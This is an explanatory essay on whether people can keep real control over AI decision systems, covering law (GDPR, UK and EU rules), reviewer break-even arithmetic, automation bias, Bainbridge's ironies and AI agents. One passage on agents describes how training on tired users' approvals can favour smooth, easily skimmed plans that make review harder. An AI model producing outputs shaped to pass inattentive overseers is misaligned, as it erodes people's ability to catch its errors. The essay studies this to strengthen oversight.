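# AI ethics boards and human oversight of AI: whether people can keep the final say in practice

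## What it means for people to have the final say over AI

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system proposes or does, and can change it or stop it. For example, an AI system in a public benefits office compares a claim for housing support with thousands of earlier claims and recommends refusing it. A caseworker sees the recommendation on her screen and must press either "approve" or "reject" before any letter goes out. She is the reviewer, the person who checks the system's output and may overrule it.

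People are also meant to decide earlier. The company that built the system may have an AI ethics board, a group that reviews the ethics of an organisation's AI work, with powers that range from giving advice to blocking a product. The board doesn't see individual claims, but it judges the product itself, including whether a benefits office should have it at all. The caseworker has to judge each claim with the system she is given.

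People have the final say over an AI system when they have both the right and the practical ability to accept, change or stop what it proposes. The right is easier to grant than the ability. A caseworker who must clear eighty claims in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If a file takes twenty minutes to read, her power to reject the system's proposal gives the claimant little protection. This is nominal oversight, meaning review that exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome when it should.

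The caseworker with two buttons is a human in the loop, because each decision waits for her approval. If her office instead let the system send out decisions on its own while she monitored them and stepped in when something looked wrong, she would be a human on the loop. Two habits can make her oversight ineffective in either role. Automation complacency means checking a system less because it is usually right, and so missing its failures. For example, after five hundred sound recommendations, she might stop opening the payslips. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the system's advice over other evidence. She might open a payslip, see that it contradicts the system, and go with the system anyway, or she might overlook a dependent child because the system didn't flag one.

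### Levels of automation

The two loops are points on a longer scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater machines, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a task. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without any human involvement.

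The caseworker's job differs considerably at three of the levels in between. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to "grant in full", "grant in part" and "ask for more documents", and she picks one and writes the decision herself. At level 5 the computer proposes a single option and carries it out if she approves, as on the screen with two buttons. At level 6 it also proposes a single option, but carries it out unless she vetoes it within a set time, such as by the end of the day.

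Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens to claims she is too busy to review. At level 5 they stay undecided, and the backlog puts pressure on her to approve faster, while at level 6 they go through as the system proposed.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, added that one number per system is too crude. They separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each of which designers can automate to a different degree. In the benefits office, the caseworker may choose the action entirely by herself and still depend on a system that selected which documents she sees and reduced them to a risk score, so that most of the judgement was made before the case reached her.

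### Formal and real authority

A level of automation describes who is supposed to do what, but not whether the person who approves a decision has any control over the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

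In their model, a boss has the right to choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, and a subordinate proposes one. Both spend effort finding out what the projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, her best move is to approve his proposal, provided their interests are close enough, because picking blindly could mean choosing a disastrous project. If the boss finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. The caseworker is in the boss's position. If she works out the right answer herself in one claim out of five, and the system produces a recommendation every time, the system settles 80% of the claims, even though she signs all of them.

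In the model, she also has a reason why she might not check more. Suppose a right decision is worth *B* to her, and the proposal matches what she would have chosen, had she known the facts, with probability *α*. She gets *B* if she knows the facts and *αeB* on average if she doesn't, so she gains *B* × (1 − *αe*) from finding out. This gain shrinks as the system improves. If the system makes a recommendation on every claim (*e* = 1) and is right 60% of the time, the gain is 0.4*B*. At 98% it is 0.02*B*, a twentieth as much, while the file takes just as long to read. On this account, complacency can be a sensible response when checking takes effort and rarely improves the decision, even for someone who isn't lazy. *B* also measures only the value to the caseworker, whose pay and standing may hardly depend on catching an error that would make the claimant lose their home.

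Aghion and Tirole wrote about people in firms, and their model fits AI oversight imperfectly. An AI system need not have interests of its own, so *α* becomes the share of its recommendations that a fully informed caseworker would endorse. The boss in the model also knows when she is ignorant and gives the proposal the weight it deserves. A reviewer with automation bias does neither reliably, so she probably oversees the AI less well than the model predicts.

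The same distinction applies to boards. A board with a binding vote may get all its facts from the team that wants its product approved, and an advisory board may in effect make the decisions if executives always follow its advice. Some boards have neither kind of authority. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements.

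### What the law requires

European law limited fully automated decisions long before modern AI. In 1978, France barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour solely on automated processing, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, and a 1995 EU directive applied the idea more broadly. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal effects on someone, such as the refusal of a social benefit, or similarly significant ones. An organisation may take such a decision only where a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

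Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the meaning of "solely". If any human presence were enough to avoid the article, an office could do so by hiring someone to press a button. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, which, Rijo notes, call for meaningful involvement and "not a token review".

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely a person is to repay a debt. Banks buy the score and decide for themselves whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is already an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that there would be a way around Article 22 if only the bank's act counted as the decision, as quoted in Law360's *Major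 EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had the formal authority, and the court looked for who had the real authority. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

It is less clear how far SCHUFA reaches. The case involved an agency, a bank and a consumer, and the court was worried about the gap between the agency and the bank. A benefits office that runs its own scoring system is a different arrangement, but if it follows the system in almost all cases, it would have some trouble explaining why the court's reasoning should not apply.

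Regulators have so far had easier cases. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber disputes this and said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, carried by Euronext. The fine gives companies a strong reason to include a person in the process but little guidance on how much that person must do.

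The European Commission proposed reworking Article 22 as part of a wider package on data protection. By March 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the campaign group EDRi.

Britain, by contrast, now lets organisations take significant decisions solely by automated means, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made this change by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention on request and contest the outcome. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement"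 in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of the person. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does and does not count as meaningful.

The fullest account of "meaningful" comes from the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, which it updated in March 2026, sets five criteria. The reviewer should:

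- assess the decision at a point where doing so has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These requirements apply to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, and the review must happen before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also wants a record of what the reviewer did. It is doubtful that the caseworker who has six minutes for a twenty-minute file meets these criteria, since she can hardly take into account the parts she hasn't had time to read.

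The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is still a draft. The ICO listed it as "forthcoming" in its report *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026). A statutory code of practice is to follow, and courts will have to take it into account, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

Part of section 80 sets a lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Those decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Formal authority to intervene is therefore enough to meet the bar, even if the official who holds it never uses it.

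The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of some systems, whereas the GDPR attaches consequences to a person's absence. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 14*, the core of the duty is that the overseer can monitor the system, interpret its output and override it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

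Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. A provider might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough to meet the requirement. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors reviewers must catch or the time they must spend on each case.

The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But according to *Article 14 Human Oversight*, a reproduction of the legal text, the two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

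Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs its system in autumn 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

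None of these provisions requires an ethics board. Organisations create boards voluntarily, while the law relies on the reviewer. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has criticised oversight rules for relying on reviewers in this way.

### Twelve optimistic assumptions about oversight

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published its paper in September 2025. The paper lists twelve assumptions that organisations and lawmakers make about oversight and argues that each is too optimistic. It does not interpret the law.

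People assume that an AI system will only meet conditions its designers planned for, and that it will pass unusual cases to a person. In the EDPS's example, a welfare system should alert someone when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared, but it will do so only if somebody built the alert. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if it has no way to hand the case to a person.

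Most of the other assumptions concern what happens when a reviewer receives a recommendation. One is that the recommendation does not influence her judgement, and another is that her presence means the decision is not automated. In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this and recommends that organisations presume the system is deciding when reviewers rely heavily on it.

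The paper also questions whether reviewers have the authority and the means to override a recommendation. A reviewer may fear the consequences of rejecting one that later turns out to be right. Her fear is reasonable, because she would bear the blame alone, whereas she would share it with the system if she followed bad advice. Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using it.

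Organisations also assume that a person and a machine together outperform either alone, that explanations of the output help the reviewer, and that the reviewer will make up for defects in the system. The EDPS considers the last assumption wrong, and also dangerous because it gives organisations an excuse to deploy a poor system and test it too little.

The remaining three assumptions are that the reviewer knows what to do, is able to do it and wants to. On ability, the EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", Bainbridge wrote. On motivation, the EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, in which performance targets rewarded staff for the number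 of notices they issued rather than their accuracy.

The EDPS chose its cases because they went wrong. They show that each assumption can fail in practice, with real consequences, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Some of the evidence is also thin. The account of Durham, for example, relies on what observers said about the officers' habits.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. A provider can build the first two into the product, but the other two depend largely on the workloads and targets the employer sets and on what happens to people who say no. Article 14 mainly concerns design, though Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the organisation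 using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The ICO's five criteria also cover authority and training, but not targets.

The regulators also set different tests for human oversight, though they use similar words. The ICO's test of meaningful involvement is whether the reviewer has real influence over the outcome. The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it improves outcomes. A caseworker who reads every file and overrules the system whenever she disagrees, but is usually wrong when she does, would pass the ICO's test and fail the EDPS's.

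## When a human reviewer can improve on an AI system

Whether a caseworker's review improves outcomes depends on how often the system is right, how well she tells its right answers from its wrong ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the system makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refuse a claim, and is right with probability *p*. The reviewer rejects a fraction *d* of its wrong answers and a fraction *f* of its right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one corrects an error and rejecting a right one creates an error. A missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

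On an average case, review then saves (1 − *p*) × *d* × *k* and costs *p* × *f*. The saving exceeds the cost only if

*d* / *f* > *p* / ((1 − *p*) × *k*)

The left side measures the reviewer's judgement by how many times more likely she is to reject a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the ratio she needs to improve on the system, given its accuracy and the stakes.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and is right 95% of the time, and mistakes are equally serious either way (*k* = 1). The system gets 50 claims wrong and 950 right. If the caseworker catches half of the errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly rejects 3% of the right answers (*f* = 0.03), she repairs 25 errors and creates 28.5. She is almost 17 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but to break even she would need to be 19 times as likely. The table shows how the same caseworker does with a worse system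 and a better one.

| System's accuracy | Errors before review | Errors repaired | Errors created | Errors after review | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 | 4 |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 28.5 | 53.5 | 19 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 29.7 | 34.7 | 99 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. She removes more than a third of the errors when the system is 80% accurate, but more than triples them when it is 99% accurate, because a more accurate system leaves her fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct answers to change by mistake. As AI systems become more accurate, a reviewer of the same skill therefore finds it harder to improve on them.

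The ratio a reviewer needs is lower when the errors she corrects do more harm than the ones she introduces. Suppose the caseworker reviews only the refusals that the system recommends, so that *p* is the share of those refusals that are right. If she lets a wrong refusal stand, a family may lose its home, whereas if she overturns a right one, the office pays a claim it should have refused. If the wrong refusal is ten times as bad (*k* = 10), the ratio she needs at 95% accuracy falls from 19 to 1.9, which she easily exceeds. She still makes more mistakes than she corrects, but her review is worth having because the ones she corrects would have done so much more harm.

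Nobody can calculate *k* from the data, though. A housing charity and a finance ministry would probably choose different values, and the choice can determine whether the office should employ reviewers at all. The condition also leaves out the reviewer's time. At 95% accuracy and *k* = 10, she saves an average of about 22% of the cost of a wrong rejection on each claim, so the office should pay for a review only if it costs less than that.

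A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve on it, but not by following her own judgement every time. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers by researchers in psychology and law, gives the example of a medical system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose the diagnosis is yes-or-no and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the doctors override the system whenever they disagree with it, they reject 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. They are therefore four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they would need to be more than nine times as likely to improve on the system, because it gives nine right answers for every wrong one. Accuracy falls to 80% because every final answer is now the doctor's own.

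A weaker reviewer should therefore override the system only when she has good reason to think that this particular answer is wrong. The caseworker has such a reason if a claimant has just told her on the phone about a lost job that isn't in the file. Without such information, it is hard to see how she could tell that the answer was wrong. According to In-Mind, research finds that where AI systems exceed human expertise, human involvement tends to make the systems' decisions less accurate.

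The result also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose the 95% system can flag the 100 claims with the lowest confidence scores, and that these include 30 of its 50 errors. If the caseworker reviews only those 100, with the same *d* and *f* as before, she corrects 15 errors and introduces about two. Reviewing a tenth of the claims therefore produces a net gain, whereas reviewing all of them produced a net loss. However, nobody checks the other 20 errors, which are in claims with higher confidence scores.

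Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a more formal version of this idea. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, limiting the person's choice in this way makes the joint decisions more accurate.

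### Why checking less can be rational

The table treats *d* as fixed, but the share of errors a reviewer catches depends on her effort, and in Aghion and Tirole's model that effort brings less benefit as the system improves. Suppose the caseworker catches 80% of errors if she reads the whole file, which takes twenty minutes. With a system that is 95% accurate, she finds one error in every 25 files, or roughly one per working day. At 99%, she finds one in every 125 files, which takes her more than a forty-hour week. At 99.9%, she reads for over ten weeks to find one. If claimants are waiting on the phone, she may well do more good by taking their calls than by reviewing files.

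Sterz and colleagues also think it is rational for people to turn to other tasks when a system is reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can become what Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

So a more accurate system can make it harder for a reviewer to help, both by raising the ratio she needs and by giving her less reason to look. If her detection rate at 99% accuracy drops from 50% to 20%, she has to reject fewer than about 0.2% of the right answers to do any good when *k* = 1. A reviewer who approves everything has *d* = *f* = 0, so she does no direct damage to accuracy. But her salary is still a cost, and other people get the false impression that somebody is checking.

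### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described this trap in industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

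Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has only monitored the process for years may have become inexperienced again, and he has to step in when something has already gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

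Experiments going back to 1950 showed that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She added that if people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use a method and pace they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since they give operators the least practice. That investment could offset some of the savings for an organisation that bought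 the system to reduce staff costs.

Her paper is a short review of other people's studies, and a control room differs from a benefits office, where a claim doesn't get out of control while the caseworker thinks about it. The caseworker also has to act on every claim. The half-hour limit applies to people who mostly watch, so it is a bigger problem for a human on the loop. Loss of skill is a problem for both the caseworker and the human on the loop. A caseworker who hasn't assessed a claim from scratch for three years may no longer recognise a bad assessment.

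### From control rooms to AI agents

Bainbridge's argument now also applies to AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by themselves, for example by searching files, running programs and sending messages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Someone supervising an agent has to judge its plan, its choice of tools and a long stream of intermediate steps, rather than a single output such as a risk score. The steps often appear faster than she can read them. Many agents ask for permission, and after enough requests people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". They cite research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

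They also describe a feedback loop that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers may use people's approvals as a signal for training the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder.

Review can lose its value this way even if users stay alert. Suppose the 95% system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, reviewers can recognise 25 of them, and the developer uses their corrections to eliminate those 25. Accuracy rises to 97.5%, but reviewers can recognise none of the remaining errors, so *d* is now zero. If they still reject 3% of right answers, their review only does harm. The developer would need another way to find errors, such as checking what later happened in each case.

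Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Users could record their own view before they see the agent's, verify consequential steps explicitly, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers could rotate people between tasks and make sure that nobody who approves an agent's work benefits from the approval. They could also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors probably avoid this problem only if they are rare and the employer tells reviewers about them afterwards.

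The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts that they would help, but notes that people rarely study explanations in depth and that no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences reproduces the weaknesses of the people who supply them.

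The reply about adaptation is the least secure. It rests partly on users' own reports and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, which the paper calls "initial evidence". More generally, much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, while the slogan is about people who oversee it. It is reasonable to apply this evidence to coding agents, because the user and the overseer are the same person. It applies less clearly to a caseworker who reviews a system's recommendations and still interviews claimants herself. Whether her skills decline probably depends on how much of the original work she keeps doing.

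### When the AI is far more accurate than the reviewer

On some medical tasks, the gap in ability between an AI system and its potential reviewers is already wide. In October 2026 Microsoft AI published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system simulates a panel of clinicians that decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. The researchers tested it on their own benchmark, introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which requires a doctor or an AI system to work towards the diagnosis step by step. Earlier comparisons with doctors usually relied on multiple-choice questions, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

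On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Generalist physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without. On emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These figures come from a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), which also relays TechCrunch's objection that real hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The 36% is therefore a fair estimate of what a generalist would contribute as a reviewer, but not of what a good hospital could.

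If one of these physicians replaced the system's diagnosis with her own whenever the two differed, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. Suppose instead that she is more selective, rejecting only half of the system's wrong diagnoses and finding the right one in 36% of those cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the system gets 170 wrong, of which she rejects 85 and corrects about 31. She cancels that gain if she also rejects 31 of the 830 right diagnoses, which is less than 4% of them. She may correct fewer than 31, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average for people too.

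The study doesn't show how well such a physician would do, because it compared physicians and the system working separately. Her value depends on whether she can recognise the system's mistakes, which their separate accuracy scores don't measure. The cases were also simulated, and at a real bedside she might notice something missing from the record. Lapid reports that Microsoft plans to test the system next in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where it will help decide which waiting patients are most urgent.

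The physician's wrong rejections do less harm if they lead to a second opinion or another test instead of replacing the system's diagnosis. A wrong rejection then causes a delay, while a missed error may still be fatal. With *k* = 10, the same physician could question up to 37% of correct diagnoses before her review did more harm than good. She may therefore be much more useful if she can send a case back than if she has to decide it alone.

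### Whether the right conditions make oversight effective

Sterz and colleagues are fairly optimistic about human oversight if the reviewer meets four conditions, which the EDPS later adopted. They also show how each can fail. The reviewer has no "causal power" if the stop button doesn't work, and she lacks "epistemic access" if she knows too little about the risk or how to reduce it. She may lose "self-control" if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A hiring manager who must also keep a system fair may lack "fitting intentions" if fairness gets in the way of filling the post.

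They argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. If that is right, an employer who gives the caseworker six minutes to review a file that takes twenty cannot fairly blame her for missing an error on the last page, because she never had the knowledge that responsibility requires.

The four conditions help explain the values of *d* and *f*. Time pressure limits what the reviewer can know, so she misses errors. If she has to file a report each time she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful answer pass. A badly designed job can also lead to too many overrides, because some people override outputs to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) combines the four conditions with research on work design, and suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes reviewers more likely to have the right intentions.

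Three medical researchers, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, proposed a similar list for hospitals in a 2026 Duke Health commentary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. They wrote that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. The researchers want hospitals to secure these from the moment they buy a system until they retire it, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

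Both lists are useful for finding out why review fails, but they give less assurance that it will succeed. A physician could have training, an hour per case, full authority and the best intentions, and still be unable to tell which of MAI-DxO's diagnoses are wrong. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she would then lack epistemic access, so nobody can verify that condition just by inspecting her training and schedule. Someone has to measure whether she catches errors. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how effective oversight must be in a given setting. The break-even condition supplies a minimum, at least where people can agree on what counts as an error and how serious it is.

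### Who should have to prove that review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that such policies assume without examination that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary of the analysis, the documents call for limits on fully automated decisions and emphasise human discretion, but the evidence suggests that people may supervise AI systems poorly.

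Green also argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed system. An agency that could not otherwise defend an unreliable algorithm can point to the caseworker who checks every decision. Green would therefore require institutions to show evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on that oversight.

There is good evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-risk fields when a human is involved. In-Mind cites a growing number of studies with this finding and notes that even a purely symbolic human can have this effect. Patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even though her approval made it no more accurate. It is harder to show that oversight rules have led governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, since nobody can observe what the same agency would have done without the rule.

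A benefits office could meet Green's demand by giving its caseworkers several hundred old claims with known answers, along with the system's recommendations, and counting how many wrong recommendations and how many right ones they reject. The trial would have to reproduce the six-minute limit, and even then people who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual. The office should also find out how often caseworkers err without the system. If they get 15% of claims wrong, a reviewed system that gets 5% wrong is an improvement on the old process, even if the review adds nothing.

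Even if a trial fails, the office may still need people. A claimant may want someone to explain the refusal and listen to an objection, and In-Mind includes transparency and the chance to contest a decision among the benefits of human involvement. But a caseworker who handles complaints can provide both without approving every claim in advance. An office that keeps reviewers to explain decisions and hear objections should not advertise them as a safeguard against errors.

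### Systems designed to be safe without expert review

If reviewers can't pass such a trial, one response is to stop depending on them. Law professor W. Nicholson Price II proposes this for parts of medicine, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Price argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to evaluate medical AI, yet American regulators leave much of the responsibility with them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves many such products, emphasises in its guidance that clinicians should be able to review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgement.

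For now, Price would give clinicians limited and clearly defined oversight tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, regulators would test AI systems as independent tools that must work with minimal clinician oversight, and experts would then audit random samples of cases over time. Price also expects this to widen access to care, since a rural clinic without a specialist gains little from a system that is safe only when a specialist checks it.

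The proposal fits cases in which the reviewer needs a ratio that no one is likely to achieve. Microsoft's study resembles the kind of test the proposal calls for, since the system worked through the cases by itself, though not with real patients. Audits also have an advantage over routine review, because an auditor can spend an hour on a case and look up what happened to the patient, while the clinician has to decide in minutes without knowing the outcome.

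In one of Price's own examples, however, an algorithm that detected pneumonia from X-rays performed well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital's surroundings instead of the patients' symptoms. A system can therefore pass a test without a reviewer at one hospital and be much less accurate at another, where a reviewer would be worth having. Random audits would reveal a large drop in accuracy. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, a sample of 200 cases would on average contain ten errors instead of two. But by then patients would already have received the wrong treatment, so each hospital would need to test the system on its own patients before relying on it. Price acknowledges that many smaller hospitals lack the staff and expertise to do this.

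Bainbridge faced a similar choice with plant failures that happen within seconds, too fast for any operator to understand. She concluded that such plants need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Price's proposal should likewise rule out using an AI system that is too unreliable to work alone and whose errors reviewers cannot catch, because adding a reviewer would not make it safe.

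## Experiments on whether people notice an AI system's errors

Researchers can measure whether reviewers catch a system's errors if they know the right answer to every case. They make the system give some wrong answers and record which answers people reject. In the break-even condition, *d* is the share of wrong answers that people reject, and *f* is the share of right answers they reject. Most experiments report only one of these shares, or just the final accuracy.

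### Watching for rare signals

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited comes from wartime research. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched their screens, the more blips they missed.

Mackworth recreated the task with a kind of clock, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). A thin hand moved in regular steps around a blank white background, and the observer had to report every double jump. About 12 of these occurred per half-hour in a watch that usually lasted two hours, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Mackworth published the results in 1948. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on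 armoured vehicle crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that.

The chapter also covers later experiments, in which people detected a smaller share of signals when the signals were rarer and when the harmless events between them came faster. A more accurate AI system makes errors rarer, and a larger caseload makes cases come faster, so either change would probably lower *d*.

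As a watch goes on, observers miss more signals but also raise fewer false alarms. In many studies, they had mainly become more reluctant to report anything, rather than worse at seeing the signals. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent work in which this reluctance and brief lapses of attention were the most robust predictors of the decline in detection. A reviewer who became more reluctant in this way would let more errors through but also reject fewer right answers, so *f* would fall along with *d*.

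### Monitoring a machine that monitors something else

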